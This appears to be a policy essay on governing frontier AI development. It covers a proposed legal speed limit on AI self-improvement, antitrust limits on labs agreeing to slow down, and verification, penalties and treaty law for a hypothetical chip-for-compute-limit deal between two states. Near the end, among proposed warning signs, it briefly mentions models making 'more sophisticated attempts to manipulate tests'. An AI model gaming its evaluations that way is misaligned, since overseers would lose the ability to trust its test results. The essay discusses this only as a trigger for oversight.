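On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei proposed that the law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

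Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait a set time before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

Anthropic might accept a 14-day wait on its own but want a law for a 90-day wait. To see why, suppose hypothetically that each model helps to build the next, and no useful work happens during the wait.

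| Time needed to build a model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

At today's slower pace, a developer that waits 14 days loses little to a rival that doesn't wait. If AI cut the time to build a model to 30 days, a developer that waited 90 days each time would produce three models a year while its rival produced twelve. The wait slows the process most when AI is advancing fastest, which is also when a company that waits alone falls furthest behind. The losses would be smaller in practice because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

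Critics doubt both the plan and the company. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that regulators can't yet reliably tell which models are dangerous, so a regulator's approval might only make risky work look safe.

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI likes much of the essay but points to Anthropic's lobbying. The one federal bill the company has supported would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says he will make stronger legislation a priority. Anthropic's support for a specific bill would be better evidence than another essay, because a company that privately prefers weak rules loses nothing by praising strong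 ones that have little chance of passing.

The chance of a US law on AI has improved. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders want an AI bill. But Trump opposes broad restrictions and can veto a bill, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house.

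### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Even if the leading companies wanted a common limit, agreeing on one could break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In a comment on a government inquiry into collaboration between competitors, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, says the central question is whether an arrangement harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A promise by the main AI developers not to build better models appears to do both.

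*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic raised as a possibility earlier that year. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. Amodei's September essay likewise calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

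The antitrust risk depends on what a company promises. A company that invites evaluators in and hopes others will follow has made no agreement with anyone, and companies that share methods for testing models don't restrict anyone's output. A public offer to hold back if a rival does the same is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had told investors that it would stop undercutting its main rival if the rival did likewise. That case concerned prices, and a court might well be more lenient toward an agreement to prevent a catastrophe, but company lawyers would have to give their advice before any court had ruled on one.

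Penalties for outsiders would make the legal problem worse. Nvidia signed the White House accord and supplies chips that most developers need, so the signatories could in theory ask it to stop selling to companies that refuse an audit. Competitors who jointly cut off a rival's supplies risk an antitrust case for organising a boycott. A government that restricted the sales itself would avoid this problem.

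Altman has suggested using the accord to discuss a common limit. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* quotes him as saying that discussing perplexity could further the accord's goals. The companies have agreed to meet regularly anyway, and talking about how to measure progress is fairly safe legally. But Trump's signature would not protect them if they then agreed on a limit, because the Supreme Court held in Socony-Vacuum (1940) that officials' tacit approval does not make an agreement between competitors lawful.

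Congress could solve the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself, since a company that obeys a law has not conspired with its rivals. It could also exempt approved safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision. An exemption would let willing companies make conditional promises, while a legal limit would also bind those that refuse.

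### Developers who give their models away

Open-weight developers publish their trained models' files for anyone to download and run. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether they would accept a shared ceiling on perplexity. These developers have less to lose by refusing than a company that sells access to its models. If a country bars an open-weight developer from its market, the developer may lose little revenue there, and people can still download the files elsewhere.

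The EU deals with part of this problem through the Commission's guidelines. If a developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the developer's duties. The Commission can fine that company even if the developer has no office or customers in Europe. This discourages businesses from using untested models, but it does not stop developers from training and publishing them.

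Some open-weight developers depend on markets or computing power that others can withhold. Meta, which has published many of its models, earns its money from advertising, much of it in Europe. A smaller laboratory may have no such business but still rent chips from a cloud provider. Governments could make that rental conditional on safety tests. They would have to do so before training finishes, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. If the developer trains in China on Chinese chips, only the Chinese government can impose the condition.

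Leading companies would not need every open-weight developer to join at the start. They could promise to keep a common ceiling until an outsider's model came within, say, six months of it, and then decide together whether to continue. This would protect them from being overtaken, so they might agree to it sooner than to an unconditional limit. However, the fastest-advancing outsider would determine the end date, and could learn from the models the members had already released.

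## Who enforces a linked promise, and what happens when one track fails?

A government that accepts a linked limit can still break it. In a hypothetical agreement, state A supplies state B with 10,000 advanced chips a month, each about as powerful as Nvidia's H100. In return, B keeps every training run on its territory below 10²⁶ operations. The two governments negotiated the chip supply and the limit in separate tracks, then wrote the link into both texts. A may stop shipments if B breaks the limit, and B may drop the limit if shipments stop without good reason.

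If the texts don't say who must act first, the agreement can fail without a breach, since each government can wait indefinitely for the other. A can't recover chips once B has them, so before shipping any it wants inspectors to confirm that B is keeping the limit. B can't take back what inspectors learn, so it wants chips before it lets them in. Small alternating steps would help, because each side would risk little at any one step. For example, B could declare its data centres and A could ship the first 10,000 chips, then inspectors could visit the largest sites and A could ship the next 10,000.

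### Which triggers can inspectors check?

B can tell whether A has kept its promise by counting the chips that arrive, but A has the much harder task of establishing that nobody in B has trained a model above the limit.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated how close 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips are to working. Inspectors could visit declared data centres now, and power readings could show roughly how much computing a site does, though not whether it is training AI or simulating the climate. Chips that count their own operations, and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and that enough of them would be in use four years after that.

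A sensor outside the chip might be ready sooner. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a laboratory test in which this approach flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short time windows when a chip was doing undeclared training. The test covered one chip running a small model, which is far from monitoring a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

None of these methods helps if B trains its model at a site it has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can find most sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may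 do better.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s perform about 10²² operations in a week. At that speed, hidden sites of different sizes would take the following times to reach two possible limits.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 years | 31 years | No |
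| 1,000 | 16 weeks | 3 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 11 days | 16 weeks | Usually, unless B conceals it |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 11 days | Very probably, because it is hard to conceal |

A limit of 10²⁶ is much easier to verify than one of 10²⁵, because a site too small for satellites to find would need years to exceed the higher limit.

B could evade this by combining several small sites, a problem that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also raises. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though the leading models are far larger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblower programmes and tracking chips from the factory onwards could still work against scattered sites.

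Limits on research would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a violator could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then use the results in a large training run at a monitored site. The agreement between A and B restricts only the size of training runs, so B's models could keep improving even if B complied fully.

### Who declares a breach?

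In the agreement's second year, A's intelligence agency reports a hidden site with 10,000 chips. B says it is a weather centre. Aarne and Petrie expect national agencies to report such suspicions to an international body, as they do with nuclear weapons technology. But A may not want to reveal how it found the site, and if it doesn't, B can dismiss the accusation as an excuse to stop deliveries.

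Past agreements often gave an accused state or its allies a way to block a response. Wasil and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot impose sanctions itself. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions. Under the US-Russian nuclear arms treaties, a joint commission decides by consensus, so it can't find a government in breach without that government's agreement.

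Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a single veto in the Security Council could restore UN sanctions instead of blocking them. If any remaining participant reported serious non-compliance, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China denied that they were legally valid. A and B could adopt a similar rule, under which shipments stop 30 days after an independent panel finds a breach unless both governments agree to continue them.

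An automatic stop to shipments would also help if A preferred to ignore a suspected breach. A's chipmakers lose sales every month that shipments are suspended, so they have reason to tell their government that the weather centre is probably genuine. The United States has already put a trade deal with China ahead of punishing Chinese hackers.

The Financial Action Task Force's reluctance to list great powers extends to China, which it has never put on the grey list. FDD (2019), an American think tank that favours a hard line on China, argued that the task force's own evaluation of China was bad enough to justify a closer review. China was then about to take over the task force's presidency.

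### Why a larger penalty can backfire

The governments have to settle the penalty before B decides whether to sign. A heavy penalty deters cheating, but it can also put B off joining, because inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent. B can join and comply, join and cheat, or stay out, which is worth 0 to it. Its choice depends on seven quantities:

- V, the value of membership
- C, the cost of keeping the limit
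- G, the extra gain from cheating
- H, the cost of hiding it
- F, the loss from a penalty
- q, the chance of a penalty if B cheats
- e, the chance of a penalty by mistake if B complies

Complying is worth V − C − eF to B, and cheating is worth V + G − H − qF. As long as a cheat is more likely than an honest member to face a penalty, B joins and complies only if

(G + C − H) / (q − e) < F < (V − C) / e.

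The left side is the smallest penalty that makes cheating worse than complying, and the right side is the largest penalty an honest B would risk by joining.

Suppose that membership is worth 10 units a year to B and keeping the limit costs 6. Cheating avoids that cost and gains another 3, but hiding it costs 1. The inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly penalise an honest member one time in ten. B will join and comply only if the penalty is between 20 and 40 units. If it is 10, B joins and cheats, because cheating is worth 7 on average and complying is worth 3. If it is 50, cheating is worth −13 and complying is worth −1, so B stays out.

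| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of a wrongful penalty | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty B would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20 | 40 |
| 25% | 10% | 53 | 40 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 40 |
| 50% | 5% | 18 | 80 |

If inspectors catch only a quarter of cheats, no penalty works, because one large enough to deter cheating would also keep B out. Better detection lowers the penalty that A needs without making membership less attractive to an honest B. Fewer false alarms help both to deter cheating and to persuade B to join. But Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other computing for AI training, so governments could not yet calculate how large a penalty an honest state would accept.

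Cutting off B's chips may not be a large enough penalty. If chips account for all 10 units that B gets from membership each year, B loses at most 10 units in a one-year cut-off. A would have to threaten a cut-off of more than two years, and longer if B could recover part of the loss by training openly. Combining the cut-off with a penalty under a trade agreement could also make up the difference.

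In a larger agreement, the value of membership would depend on how much of the world's AI capacity the agreement covered and reliably checked. Suppose membership were worth 15 units to B at full coverage and 7.5 at half coverage, and the penalty were 30. B would then join only once coverage exceeded 60 percent.

### Suspending all of the package or part of it

Suppose the panel finds that the weather centre has been training a large model. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows one party to a bilateral treaty to end it, or suspend it "in whole or in part", if the other commits a material breach. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run above the limit would qualify, but a late report probably would not.

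The rules are stricter when a treaty has many parties. The other parties can suspend the treaty for the offender or for everyone if they agree unanimously. A state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party can suspend its own obligations only if the breach radically changes every party's position, which a secret training run by a leading AI power might well do.

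Article 65 requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. That is almost long enough for a hidden site with 10,000 chips to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Article 60 lets governments write their own procedure into the treaty, so A and B should specify a faster one.

Suspending everything is the simplest response and the most frightening threat. But if A stops all shipments over a late declaration, B has no more chips to lose and might as well start a forbidden training run the next day. If A holds back one month's delivery, B still has the rest to protect. A is also more likely to carry out a small threat. The texts could set out a scale like this one:

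| Breach | What A suspends | What B must do to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Late declaration of a site | One month's shipment | Declare the site and admit inspectors |
| A declared run slightly above the limit | Half the shipments for a year | Stop using the model and accept an audit |
| A hidden site | All shipments and any rented computing | Open the site and move its chips to monitored ones |

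Partial suspension fails if B gains more from a breach than it loses from the penalty. If B loses 5 units when half its shipments are suspended for a year, but a larger model is worth 7, B will train the model and accept the loss. The scale therefore needs a further step for repeated breaches. The task force on money laundering similarly supports its lists with three years of follow-up reviews after each evaluation (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025).

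Inspections should continue even if everything else stops. Wasil and colleagues write that Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, though both Russia and the United States said they would keep to its limits on warheads. Without inspections, neither could easily confirm the other's compliance. In Iran, by contrast, inspections continued after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. Inspectors found that Iran complied at first, then gradually stopped as American sanctions intensified.

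The Iran deal linked sanctions relief to nuclear limits, and it shows how the failure of one half can cause the other to fail. The American government objected partly to Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts, which the deal did not cover. Similarly, A might stop supplying the chips over a tariff dispute, and B would then drop a limit it had been keeping.

MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* would avoid this danger by keeping export controls out of technical talks on AI safety. That makes sense for the talks they have in mind, in which experts exchange testing methods without making binding commitments. It wouldn't work for B, which accepts the limit only to get the chips. A and B could instead agree that only breaches they have listed in advance can interrupt shipments, and that incident reports continue during any dispute.

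Restoring the link is harder than suspending it. While the treaty is suspended, Article 72 obliges both sides not to obstruct its resumption. A could resume shipments within weeks, but B can't untrain its model, and it could delete the files in front of inspectors while keeping a copy. A might instead ask for compensation, such as a lower limit for B over the next two years or permission to train one model of the same size. The second option would restore the balance but leave two models above the limit.

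### What trade law allows against outsiders

B's limit applies only on its own territory, so B's largest developer could train on rented chips in state C, which has made no commitments. A and B could prevent this by extending the limit to B's companies wherever they train. The limit still wouldn't cover C's own developers, and A and B might want to keep those developers out of the A and B markets.

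If all three belong to the World Trade Organization, its rules restrict what A and B can do. Members generally may not favour one member's goods over similar goods from another, and the main treaty on goods prohibits most import and export bans. The treaty on services also prohibits discrimination. A and B would need to rely on the general or security exceptions in these treaties, as Trager and colleagues do.

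The WTO's general exceptions cover measures necessary to protect human life or health. A dispute over shrimp shows how WTO judges decide whether such a measure is arbitrary discrimination. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the judges accepted the ban's aim under a related exception for natural resources. They still ruled against the ban, partly because it required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that recognised equally effective programmes elsewhere.

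By analogy, A and B would have a better case if they admitted any model that had passed an equivalent test, even if its developer was based in C. Excluding a tested model just because C had not signed would be hard to justify as a health measure. A ban on importing cars designed with the help of C's models would be even harder to justify.

The security exceptions let a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain cases, including trade in military supplies and emergencies in international relations. The United States says that each government decides for itself whether the exceptions apply. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia. It ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' argument that security justified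 its tariffs on steel and aluminium. A restriction on chips with military uses would probably fit the exceptions better than a ban on goods with none.

Enforcement of these rules is weak. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, so a government that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing. C's power to retaliate may therefore matter more to A and B than the law.

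They could also ask WTO members for a waiver. Governments obtained one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, which bans trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. But members normally grant waivers by consensus, so C could try to block one.

### Leaving the agreement, and keeping up with AI

The limit will also become outdated. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that needed 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. To keep restricting the same capabilities, A and B would have to lower the limit to an eighth of its original level. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could then reach the limit in 20 weeks instead of three years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect verification to fail first at hidden sites.

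Governments can agree in advance on how to tighten a limit. The Montreal Protocol lets a large enough majority strengthen existing controls on ozone-depleting chemicals for every party, without new ratifications. Like Leicht, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends preparing texts before a crisis. It proposes "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks with agreed red lines. B would still want to know what it would get in return for accepting a stricter limit.

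Governments also need to decide how the limit could be relaxed. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at weapons and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly cover a state that wants to leave early.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement among the NATO states and China to cap the computation used to train AI. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering preparedness for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

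A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when the outsider began building would be free of the agreement by the time the site was ready. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the clause.

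A fixed end date is easy to verify, but Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to speed up. The link between A and B makes this more dangerous the longer the agreement lasts, because A keeps delivering chips to B. After five years, A will have delivered 600,000. If they all still worked and B could use them together, they would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two days. A could reduce this risk by renting out computing power instead of selling chips, or by requiring inspections to continue after the limit expires.

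### Brakes without trust

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two rivals could agree on what would count as a catastrophe even if they never trust each other enough for a broad agreement. Wagman, who formerly chaired the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, proposes that governments agree in advance on early warning signs and on which development steps would slow or pause if those signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power.

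Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to carry consequences serious enough that complying makes strategic sense, the same condition as in the calculation of penalties. In an earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), she suggested that panels of government and company experts assess compliance. States and companies that complied would gain market access, and the others would face escalating costs.

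The proposal is a realistic starting point because it asks neither rival to accept the other's values or a permanent limit on how fast it develops AI. But some warning signs are harder to check than others. Inspectors and power readings could reveal a jump in computing at a declared site. Only people inside a company are likely to notice that a model is manipulating its tests, and a government that expects a pause to follow has reason to keep them quiet. Wagman would build on Amodei's plan for independent evaluators inside companies, but she acknowledges that they wouldn't establish whether a rival state is continuing in secret.

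The rule for pausing also affects what governments report. If a warning sign in B pauses only B's developers, B loses ground to A by reporting it. If it pauses developers in both countries, B has less reason to hide it, but whichever country is behind could exaggerate a sign to make the leader pause. A and B could start with a joint pause triggered by jumps in computing power, which they can partly check now, and add the other signs once evaluators in both countries have comparable access.
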